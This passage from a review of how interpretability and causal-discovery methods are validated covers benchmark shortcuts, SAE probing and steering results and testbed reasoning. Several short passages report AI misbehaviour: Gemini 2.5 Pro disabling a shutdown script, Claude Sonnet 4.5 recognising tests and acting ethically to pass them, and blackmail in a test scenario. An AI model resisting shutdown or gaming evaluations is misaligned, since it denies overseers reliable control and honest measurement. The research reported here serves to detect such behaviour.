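To test how well variance alone could recover the graph, Reisach and colleagues wrote a simple method, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance, predicts each one from those before it, and drops weak arrows. On raw data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. After standardisation, which makes all the variances equal, it did no better than a random order, and NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise did far worse than on raw data. They failed even when the scoring accepted any graph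 that fits the data as well as the true one. A basic greedy search that minimised squared error showed the same pattern, so NOTEARS's new way of ruling out loops was probably not the main reason for its success. Another version of GOLEM, which allows unequal noise, improved after standardisation.

Using variance is sometimes justified. If all variables have equally large noise, theory says that a least-squares score can identify the true graph, and Zheng and colleagues included simulations of this kind. But real variables come in arbitrary units. If someone records A in centimetres instead of metres, its variance rises from 1 to 10,000, and sorting by variance puts it last. Even when two variables share a unit, the effect may vary less than the cause. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from the target.

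### A clue that survives standardisation

Many researchers responded by standardising their simulated data, which removes the differences in variance but not the differences in correlation. In the chain above, the correlation between A and B is 0.83, and that between B and C is 0.94. Correlations between neighbouring variables rise along the chain because the signal grows while the noise stays the same size. It is therefore still possible to guess which end is the cause from the direction in which correlations increase.

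The table gives the share of simulated chains for which each rule found the right direction, according to Reisach and colleagues. Guessing would give 50%.

| Variables in chain | Size of weights | Variance, raw data | Variance, standardised | Correlation, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 2 | 97.5% | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| 10 | 0.5 to 2 | 99.4% | 50.0% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 65.7% | 50.3% | 55.9% |
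| 10 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 62.6% | 51.2% | 56.1% |

With the larger weights, which are close to the benchmark standard, standardising a ten-variable chain barely makes the problem harder for someone who knows what to look for.

Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, extended this idea from chains to whole graphs. They calculated each variable's $R^2$, the share of its variance that all the other variables together can predict, and found that it also tends to rise along the causal order. Changing a variable's units doesn't affect its $R^2$. But in the three-variable chain, $R^2$ is 0.69 for A, 0.91 for B and 0.88 for C, so sorting by it puts A first but swaps B and C. B has the highest value because it has a neighbour on each side to predict it from.

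On standardised simulations with 20 variables, a version of sortnregress that sorts by $R^2$ could still match or beat established methods when the clue was strong. In one common type of random graph, where a few variables have very many arrows, it beat two of them, PC and FGES, in all but the least favourable cases. (FGES is a version of the greedy search that NOTEARS had outperformed.)

The protein data again gave a different result. $R^2$ was fairly informative about the agreed order, with a sortability of 0.82, but no method did particularly well. PC made the fewest errors about the effects of interventions, averaging 43.7 over resampled datasets, compared with 48.4 for FGES and 53 for a graph with no arrows. FGES had beaten PC in the simulations, but the reversal is only suggestive because the two methods' ranges overlap and this is a single small dataset.

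### Tests against real interventions

The protein comparison depends on a graph that biologists agreed on, which could be wrong. Gentzel and colleagues avoided this problem by experimenting on software. They ran the same queries on a Postgres database under different combinations of settings, so they could measure how each setting affected outcomes such as running time. To mimic observational data, they then kept one run per query, choosing the settings according to features of the query, as a database administrator might.

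Three methods (PC, GES and MMHC) learned models from these data and predicted what each setting would do. Gentzel and colleagues scored the predictions by total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \tfrac12 \sum_o \big|P(o) - \hat P(o)\big|,$$

where $P(o)$ is the true probability of outcome $o$ under the intervention and $\hat P(o)$ is the predicted one. If a setting makes 60% of queries fast and the model predicts 80%, the distance is 0.2.

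They also generated synthetic data from models fitted to the real data, which should have made it about as realistic as simulated data can be. For a system that handles web requests, the three methods ranked in the same order on real and synthetic data, but for Postgres the order changed. The order also depended on whether the model used to generate the synthetic data came from PC or GES.

How benchmarks score graphs also matters. In simulations with GES, the number of wrong arrows was only weakly related to errors in the predicted effects. A missing arrow counts the same whether its effect is large or negligible. *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (Garant, 2016) had already reported that graph-based scores can mislead researchers choosing a method.

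*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a much larger test, using data from experiments that suppressed one gene at a time in hundreds of thousands of human cells. The data cover 622 genes in one cell line (K562) and 383 in another (RPE1). Because nobody knows the true causal graph, the benchmark measures how strongly suppressing gene A changes gene B whenever a method proposes an arrow from A to B, and how many real effects the method misses.

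On these data, methods that also learn from interventions did not beat methods that use only data from undisturbed cells, although in theory they should, and on synthetic benchmarks they do. For example, GIES, which extends GES so that it can use interventions, ranked below GES in both cell lines.

The simple baseline, sortnregress, however, ranked first of 12 methods on RPE1 and third on K562, ahead of every version of NOTEARS. Chevalley and colleagues conclude that variance in these real data carries causal information that most methods fail to exploit. The variance pattern that made the simulations too easy may therefore also exist in some real data. But one of the benchmark's scores measures changes in a gene's activity without correcting for how much that gene normally varies, which could favour a method that draws causal arrows towards the most variable genes.

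The ranking of methods also differs between the two cell lines. The rank correlation is 0.52, and GES falls from fifth place on K562 to eleventh on RPE1. Several methods could not handle all the genes together, so Chevalley and colleagues ran them on smaller groups and merged the results. This leaves some common causes unobserved within a group, which may account for part of these methods' poor performance, rather than any flaw in the simulations they were developed on.

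Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested methods on both kinds of data in November 2026. Their simulator follows the production of gene products over time, so it is closer to biology than random weighted sums. On noise-free simulated networks of ten genes, they scored the predicted arrows from 0 to 1, with more weight on avoiding false arrows than on finding every true one:

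| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| AVICI, a neural network trained on simulated causal systems | 0.92 |
| DCDI, a relative of NOTEARS that uses interventions | 0.90 |
| Mean Difference, the average change after suppressing a gene | 0.80 |
| GIES | 0.76 |
| GRNBoost2, which ignores interventions | 0.53 |

On real melanoma cells, performance was unreliable. GRNBoost2 came last in these simulations, but CausalBench ranked GRNBoost, a related method, first on K562 and second on RPE1. Much of that difference may be due to scoring, since GRNBoost finds most real effects but also returns many false ones. DCDI, however, did well in both studies.

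Simulation also let Sprengel and Velten change one condition at a time and separate causes of failure that they could not have separated with real cells alone. They found that DCDI and AVICI became competitive only with thousands of cells, and that GIES dropped to 0.30 on 40-gene networks with a different structure. Gentzel and colleagues likewise want researchers to keep using synthetic data as an early step and add real interventions afterwards.

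### Tracing nerve fibres in brain scans

In brain imaging, by contrast, a simulated test exposed a weakness that had not been visible in real data. Tractography tries to reconstruct the brain's long-range connections from scans of how water moves, since water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them. A program estimates the main direction in each small cube of tissue and joins the directions into lines. The review *40 Years of diffusion MRI in the brain* (2026) stresses that these lines are inferences, not pictures of individual fibres. If two bundles meet in one cube, the estimated directions may be the same whether the bundles cross or touch and then bend away.

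Researchers can't see the true connections in a living person's brain, so it is hard to check whether a plausible line traced from a real scan is correct. *The challenge of mapping the human connectome based on diffusion tractography* (Maier-Hein, Neher and colleagues, 2017) therefore tested many research groups' programs on a simulated scan of a brain with known fiber bundles. Most programs found at least part of most true bundles, but they also produced more false bundles than true ones, and different groups often made the same mistakes. Real scans contain the same ambiguity that caused these errors, so there is good reason to expect similar errors in them. *Building connectomes using diffusion MRI* (Sotiropoulos and Zalesky, 2017) also warned against applying tractography blindly to deep white matter.

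### How far the comparison with interpretability goes

The closest parallel between causal discovery and interpretability is that test data in both fields contained clues researchers did not intend. Variance revealed the answer in simulated random graphs, and activations on unrelated text revealed the subject of facts planted by narrow fine-tuning. Making the data look more realistic did not necessarily remove the clues. Standardised graphs still had rising correlations, and diluted training data still left traces in the logits.

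Simple baselines also came late in both fields. Sortnregress takes only a few lines of code, but it appeared three years after NOTEARS. Researchers had ranked sparse autoencoders for some time before comparing them with the partly random ones described earlier. A planted circuit could have its own version of varsortability. To test this, one could rank the components of an InterpBench model by how much their outputs vary between inputs, without any patching, and check how many of the planted ones rank near the top. If this worked nearly as well as a circuit-finding method, the benchmark would provide little evidence about that method.

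The problem of arbitrary measurement units has a counterpart in neural networks. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes its activation ten times larger without changing what the network computes. A method whose results change under this rescaling depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

The comparison with interpretability does not hold for experiments. Causal discovery is hard mainly because researchers often can't intervene, or can do so only at great expense. An interpretability researcher with access to the weights can change any activation, rerun exactly the same input and repeat this thousands of times, and so can check a proposed circuit on the real model in a way that geneticists cannot check a proposed gene network. The architecture also fixes the direction of causation within a single pass, since a later layer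 cannot affect an earlier one. The mistake of reading causal order from variance therefore has no direct equivalent in interpretability.

But intervening freely doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, since replacement values and backup components can distort an ablation's result. Interpretability researchers also have to decide which variables to look for, whereas CausalBench starts from a list of genes.

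## Judging methods by downstream tasks on real models

Researchers can also test an interpretability method on a real model without knowing what the model computes internally. They pick a useful task, such as detecting harmful requests, and check whether the method does it better than simpler tools. They can label each request as harmful or harmless, so they know the right answers.

Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind the 2025 auditing game, argues for judging interpretability methods by downstream tasks in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025). He defines a downstream task as one whose goal makes no reference to interpretability, such as "make this model more honest" rather than "find a circuit for this behaviour". He worries that some interpretability findings are illusions and that others are true but unimportant, and he expects both kinds to fail when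 someone tries to use them. One of his examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its classification. These maps looked convincing because they picked out features such as a bird's outline, eye and beak. But in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues got equally convincing maps from networks with random weights, so the maps may have done little more than trace edges.

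Marks asks for a "fair fight", in which the method beats the best simple alternative under the same conditions. The task can be artificial. He admits that one of his own methods, SHIFT, may not pass. Like the SCR test in SAEBench, SHIFT switches off the parts of a language model that seem to represent gender, to try to stop a classifier from using gender when it predicts people's professions from their biographies. Marks and his coauthors knew of only one reasonable baseline, and he later learned that deleting gendered words from the biographies worked about as well as SHIFT. Deleting words wouldn't work for every misleading correlation, but Marks concedes that SHIFT might not either.

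### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind put SAEs to this kind of test. They wanted to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B IT, including prompts with a jailbreak, which is added text meant to make the model comply. The usual tool is a linear probe, which learns a weight for every dimension of the activation $x$ and computes

$$\text{score}(x) = w \cdot x + b.$$

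An SAE probe applies the same formula to a few latents. The team expected it to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents is less able than a linear probe, with its thousands of weights, to fit accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one dataset with ordinary instructions from another. Some had one of four jailbreaks attached. Others quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as its word count. The 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts came from different datasets and used two new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks, such as repeating the request in capitals. A probe that had learned only the vocabulary of harmful requests would therefore make many mistakes.

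The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and above 0.99 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes with a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 latents, SAE probes did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

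Some of the information was already missing from the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. On familiar prompts, a linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 lower. A researcher who checked only familiar prompts would have thought the SAE kept nearly all the relevant information.

SAEs did help clean the data. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed such clues before the final comparison, which also improved the linear probes. The final scores therefore understate what the SAEs contributed, although Smith and colleagues think simpler methods might have found the same clues.

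They are no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should have beaten the linear probe. Harmful intent may depend on many concepts, and a latent can track an accidental clue as cleanly as a real one. Their SAEs may also have missed the relevant concepts or represented them imprecisely. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the linear probe is clearly the better choice for this task, since it performed better and took less compute.

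The team then gave basic SAE research a lower priority, though they said this experiment alone would not have been enough to justify the change. Other groups had also reported poor results using SAEs for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The few clear successes came from narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions. Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour.

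### More datasets and more concepts

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on 113 classification datasets, which makes it less likely that the earlier result came from a task that suited SAEs badly. Its main results are on Gemma-2-9B, and it repeats the central ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

They asked whether a researcher who already has five standard methods gains anything from adding SAE probes. For each dataset, the researcher picks the method with the best validation score and applies it to the test data. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A researcher who has the SAE probe will choose it and score 0.87 instead of 0.89. Adding a method can therefore lower test performance if its validation score is misleadingly high. In ordinary conditions, this procedure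 selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions where they expected SAEs to have an advantage: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels and a shift in the type of text. On average, SAE probes didn't help in any of them. Some of the failures after a shift came from irrelevant latents. For example, a probe for the phrase "living room" included a latent for objects and materials in scientific experiments. When a language model ranked the latents by relevance and the researchers kept only the top-ranked one, AUROC on the shifted text rose by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another, but a third task needed all eight latents.

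In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels report that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but the advantage disappeared once they had worked hard enough on a baseline. They had wanted SAEs to win, which makes their negative result more credible.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering as well as detection. They sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, using the published labels of SAE latents. For detection, a method has to recognise text that contains the concept. For steering, it has to make the model bring the concept into its reply to an unrelated instruction. A language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$), and the overall score is

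$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but a 0 on any of the three makes the score 0. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning small add-on weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
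| SAE latent with the matching published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

SAEs did poorly on both tasks, but the order of the other methods changed. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. For the nine methods with scores on both tasks, the rank correlation is only 0.33. A ranking may not carry over even from one task to another on the same model, so testing on a real model doesn't remove the problem of transfer.

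### Were the tests fair?

A high detection score on AxBench may also reflect vocabulary and be weak evidence of how the model represents the concept. Word counts reached 0.914, even though the test included passages that used the concept's words in a different sense. Researchers usually respond by changing the data between training and testing, as the DeepMind team did with its new jailbreaks, and by including crude baselines that have access only to the suspected shortcut. These checks make a misleading high score less likely, but they depend on someone thinking of the right shortcut, and it took Marks some time to hear of the one for SHIFT.

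SAEs may also have lost because of poor engineering. Wu and colleagues partly blame the published labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss broader concepts. When they used labelled examples to choose the latent, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering didn't improve, perhaps because a latent that responds to a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that latents chosen for their effect on the output steer much better than those chosen for the text that activates them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that picking the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour works poorly.

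Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed this up on Gemma-2-9B. They labelled latents by matching them to the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For several of the forums, the selected latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though usually less well than prompting. This shows that some latents steer much better than AxBench suggested. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches per forum, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts from the published list, so their result doesn't mean that an SAE has a good latent for every concept a user might need. Prompting also scored higher with their labels than in AxBench, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. They also found replies that clearly matched the intended concept but got a concept rating of 0, so the scoring is not fully reliable.

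Smith and colleagues had already trained new SAEs on chat data to give them a better chance, and they acknowledge that nobody can easily tell a fixable flaw from a fundamental one, so it is hard to know when to stop making such allowances. A downstream test measures the performance of existing SAEs only. Its results are enough for choosing a tool now, but they are weaker evidence about what a better SAE could do.

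Another objection is that detection and steering are the wrong tasks. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) points out that the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept. SAEs may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, such as when an auditor wants to find out which properties of an applicant bias a model's decisions. In his follow-up, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks likewise argues that standard machine learning is better suited to problems that researchers can easily detect from a model's behaviour.

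But researchers can also test discovery, and SAEs face strong competition there too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple baselines could reveal many of the same dataset faults that SAEs do. In AuditBench, SAEs helped the investigating agent with a few hidden behaviours but not much overall. The best tests of discovery so far are themselves ground-truth testbeds with planted behaviours, because an auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model may be right or may have missed something.

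### The pragmatic position and a test before release

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and now recommended starting from a safety goal, choosing a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it on today's models, and trying the simplest methods first. They thought their progress on SAEs in 2024 had been slow because they had judged SAEs by how accurately a given number of latents could reconstruct activations. Nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable or what a lower error would allow researchers to do.

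The team is wary of exploring in toy models, GPT-2 Small and constructed model organisms, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. It still recommends finding a planted goal, where the ground truth is known, as one proxy task, provided that researchers keep asking how the task differs from the real problem. For example, a lie detector that reacts only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

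One of the team's own projects needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied. The same change didn't always work on some of OpenAI's Codex models, so even a well-tested explanation of one frontier model may not hold for another.

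Their main example of white-box work is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that represented being evaluated. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

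This was a practical success, because the audit would otherwise have relied on a misleading 0%. It is less clear what the 8% measures. The direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind's researchers consider this unlikely but important to check. Subtracting several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail in a test scenario, so the result depends on which direction the auditors choose. The auditors could check whether the model still talked about being tested, but they had no record of how it would behave if it believed a situation was real.

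It could help to train a model organism that recognises tests but behaves well whether or not it is being tested, and then subtract the direction for recognising tests. If the model began to misbehave, the intervention would be the cause. The result might still not transfer to Claude.

DeepMind's interpretability researchers searched transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training for strange behaviour. They found some awareness of being evaluated and apparent frustration, which the model's safety report briefly discussed. Anyone with the transcripts can check such findings, but such findings cover only what the model wrote.

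### The ambitious position

A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives his personal view. He argues that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning, especially on future systems that differ greatly from current ones. He also argues that ambitious research does get feedback, because researchers can replace a model's activations with what their explanation predicts and measure how much performance falls. He says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures he can think of, which leaves plenty of room for progress.

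Gao also led the work on the weight-sparse transformers mentioned earlier. He and his colleagues at OpenAI trained them on Python code and kept only the largest weights after each training step, about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. One circuit, with only nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. For each of 20 such tasks, the team replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value over the training text, and the model could still do the task. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

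The explanation of another circuit led the researchers to a surprising prediction, that the transparent model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. The model decides whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Suppose it treats a list as nested when the average exceeds 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes the list with two brackets. After ten more ordinary tokens, the average falls to 0.1, and the model closes the list with only one. The model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The ordinary models might lose count for another reason, so this doesn't prove that they contain the same circuit. But the prediction held in them, and the pragmatic researchers also accept successful predictions as evidence of understanding.

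Later studies of these models have had mixed results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights have an understandable role, far more than in the ordinary model Pythia-70M. Jacob Drori replicated the main results in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) but also found evidence that the circuits don't reflect how the full model works. This could happen because the search looks for the smallest set of parts that can do the task, whether or not the full model uses them in the same way.

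The two positions differ most over scale. Nanda's team sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough for frontier use. Gao replies that methods that can't scale may still be worth developing, since researchers who fully understood a model the size of GPT-1 would learn how to approach one the size of GPT-2. In preliminary work, his team also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, using small networks to translate between their activations, so that the sparse models could help explain the ordinary ones.

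It is also unclear how complete an explanation would have to be. In an earlier online dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant put the threshold for large models at about 99% of performance. Measured from a crude baseline, GPT-2 Small already gets most of the way to GPT-4's performance at predicting text. An explanation that accounts for 90% of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only abilities that much weaker models share, and leave out the ones that make GPT-4 potentially dangerous. The other participant doubted that researchers need close to 99%, because much of the difference between two models may come from a few places where only the stronger one gets the answer right. Explaining those places could be enough, but the overall percentage doesn't show whether an explanation covers them.

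## Is passing a testbed necessary or sufficient for trusting a method?

Both pragmatic and ambitious researchers still use testbeds, but researchers disagree about what a result shows. If passing is necessary for trusting a method, they can discard any method that fails, and if it is sufficient, they can trust any method that passes. Hardly anyone would claim that passing is strictly sufficient, but anyone who picks a tool because it topped a benchmark relies on a weaker version of that claim.

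### What a failure rules out

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, defending SynthSAEBench, argue that passing a testbed is necessary for trusting a method. Every feature in the benchmark is a direction by construction, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work in a language model, where the assumption may hold only roughly. They call this a lower-bound test. The benchmark also helps explain why SAEs do badly on language models. None of the SAEs they trained recovered even the synthetic features perfectly, so the SAEs themselves must be part of the problem, and the common explanation that real features aren't simple directions is at most partial.

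The argument relies on the unstated premise that the testbed is no harder than the real model in any respect that matters to the method. A testbed can make one assumption true and still be harder in other ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would overlap about as much as the features in their benchmark, which is less than half as much as those in the 100-dimensional data of Korznikov and colleagues. If that is right, an SAE could fail on the 100-dimensional data because of the overlap and still work on Gemma. The premise is also uncertain for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, because nobody knows which settings would match a real model.

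A testbed can also be harder because it lacks a helpful regularity. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange their directions so that the overlap is useful. Suppose the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap. A text about December then produces a weak reading for Christmas, which is a reasonable guess. If the directions were random, December would overlap with arbitrary features instead. A method that identified features partly by their neighbours could therefore fail on random directions and work well on learned ones. Exact edge patching may be a real case of a method that fails a testbed and still works, since it scored below chance on MIB's planted circuit but came first on GPT-2 Small.

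A method can work better on large networks than on small ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is developing ways to calculate a network's average output from its weights without running it. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), these calculations were more accurate than averaging over sampled inputs when the networks were wide. The blogger jamesrahenry, in *predicting a network without running* (2026), measured how deep a random network can be before sampling becomes more accurate. The limit rose from about 24 layers in networks 64 neurons wide to more than 48 in networks 1,024 neurons wide. Someone who had tested the method only on narrow networks might have given up on it, even though it works on wide ones.

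Sometimes a testbed's answer key doesn't match what the network learned. Stephen Casper trained a transformer on labels from a secret function and challenged others to recover the function from the network. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn did not find the function but made a strong case that doing so was not tractable. Casper marked the challenge as solved, with an asterisk. Their result would make sense if the network had fitted the labels without learning the function. An automatic comparison with the secret function would have counted their result as a failure.

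### What a pass leaves open

A method may pass a testbed only because the testbed lacks the difficulty that makes the method fail elsewhere. The testbed may also contain an unintended clue to the answer, as simulated causal graphs did when the variables' variances revealed their causal order.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that an explanation of a single trained network can pass on familiar data and fail on new data. They trained small two-layer transformers to predict which bracket closes next in sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. The first layer seems to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second uses the depth to attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

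Researchers often study an attention head by simplifying the vectors it compares to determine where to attend. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer of a network trained on bracket patterns by keeping only the few directions along which these vectors vary most. With four dimensions, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions. A version with eight dimensions failed on brackets nested 11 and 12 deep, where the original often succeeded.

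The simplified vectors seem to capture coarse properties, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. That is often enough to choose the right type of closing bracket. In `([]`, the next bracket to close is at depth 1, and it is also the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth. But in `([{<()>`, the next bracket to close is the curly one at depth 3, while the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth is the round one at depth 5, which is already closed. A network that could only distinguish odd depths from even ones would therefore choose the wrong type.

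Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to its top-scoring token, the simplified network matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Anyone who used it to predict the original's behaviour would have overestimated how well the original handled deeper nesting.

A similar gap appeared in somewhat larger networks trained to complete Java code. Simplifying one head at a time preserved more of the predictions on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The worst case was a head that seems to continue repeated text. After that head was simplified, the network's predictions on repeated words stayed the same 75% of the time in Java but as little as 61% in the other languages. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because nearby text is enough to predict the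 right bracket. All these networks are small, and fitting the simplifications to more varied data might narrow the gaps. Still, moving from a testbed to a language model changes the network as well as the data, so it is a bigger step than any in this experiment.

A method can also pass a testbed that measures the wrong thing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes SAE latents that match the true directions in a toy model but are causally inert, so changing them does not change what the network does. This can happen when the toy model stores two features as opposite directions. A benchmark that scores only the match between directions would pass such an SAE.

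### How much a result should change one's mind

Bayes' rule makes it possible to compare the two claims. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a method works on the target model. Methods that work there pass the testbed 90% of the time, and methods that don't work there pass it 60% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the method works is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.27}{0.69} \approx 0.39,$$

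and after a failure it is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.03}{0.31} \approx 0.10.$$

The pass raises the original probability by nine percentage points, while the failure cuts it by two thirds. These rates are invented, but they show why a testbed can be useful for ruling out methods even if it is poor at certifying them. The value of a pass depends heavily on how often bad methods also pass.

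| Pass rate of methods that don't work on the target | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

Passing is strictly sufficient only if no bad method passes, and strictly necessary only if every method that works on the target passes. If methods that work on the target passed 70% of the time and bad ones passed 60%, a failure would lower the probability that a method works on the target only to 0.24. The lower-bound argument weakens in this way when its premise is doubtful.

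Passing several testbeds is stronger evidence than passing one if the testbeds have different weaknesses. With the original rates, two independent passes raise the probability to 0.49 and three raise it to 0.59. But if the testbeds all contain the same giveaway, a method that exploits it will pass all of them, and the later passes should barely raise the probability.

Bad methods also pass more often when researchers tune them on the testbed. In ARC's 2026 contest, run with AIcrowd, entrants estimated the average outputs of random networks from their weights. The organisers graded each entry on 100 networks but showed entrants the results for only 50. jamesrahenry, who took part, reports that some entrants seem to have made hundreds of submissions to fit those 50. Another entrant then found that the public networks were unusually easy, which would happen by chance about one time in 500. The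 organisers also removed two top scores that no known technique could explain. Hidden test cases limit this kind of tuning, but many interpretability testbeds are entirely public.

Nobody has measured these pass rates for interpretability methods, because that would require a list of methods known to work or fail on real models. But researchers can roughly estimate the rate for bad methods by running a few that cannot work as intended. If a crude baseline passes, the testbed is probably nearer the top of the table.

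### Floors and ceilings for probe scores

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, makes a similar comparison for probes. The floor is the score that simple information about the input can achieve without the model. The ceiling is the best score anyone could achieve from the full input. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom and reports the share of it that a probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

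Garg tested this on small transformers that learned to combine the results of several simulated studies, a task for which he could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. When he made the individual studies noisier relative to the real differences between them, the probe's score for one important quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The score fell because the data contained less information. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so $U$ rose from 0.78 to 0.82, which means the lower score was not a sign that the transformer represented the quantity less well. A method may score lower on a real model than on a testbed for the same reason, and the lower score would then be no reason to blame the method.

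Garg also calculated floors for some well-known claims about language models and about Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the moves of a board game. The floors for places, truth and users come from counts of short strings of letters or words in the text. The Othello floor is based on which player placed each disc and ignores later flips. The first row gives $R^2$, and the others give accuracy.

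| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 (Llama-2 7B), 0.36 (70B) |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Users' age, gender, education and status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

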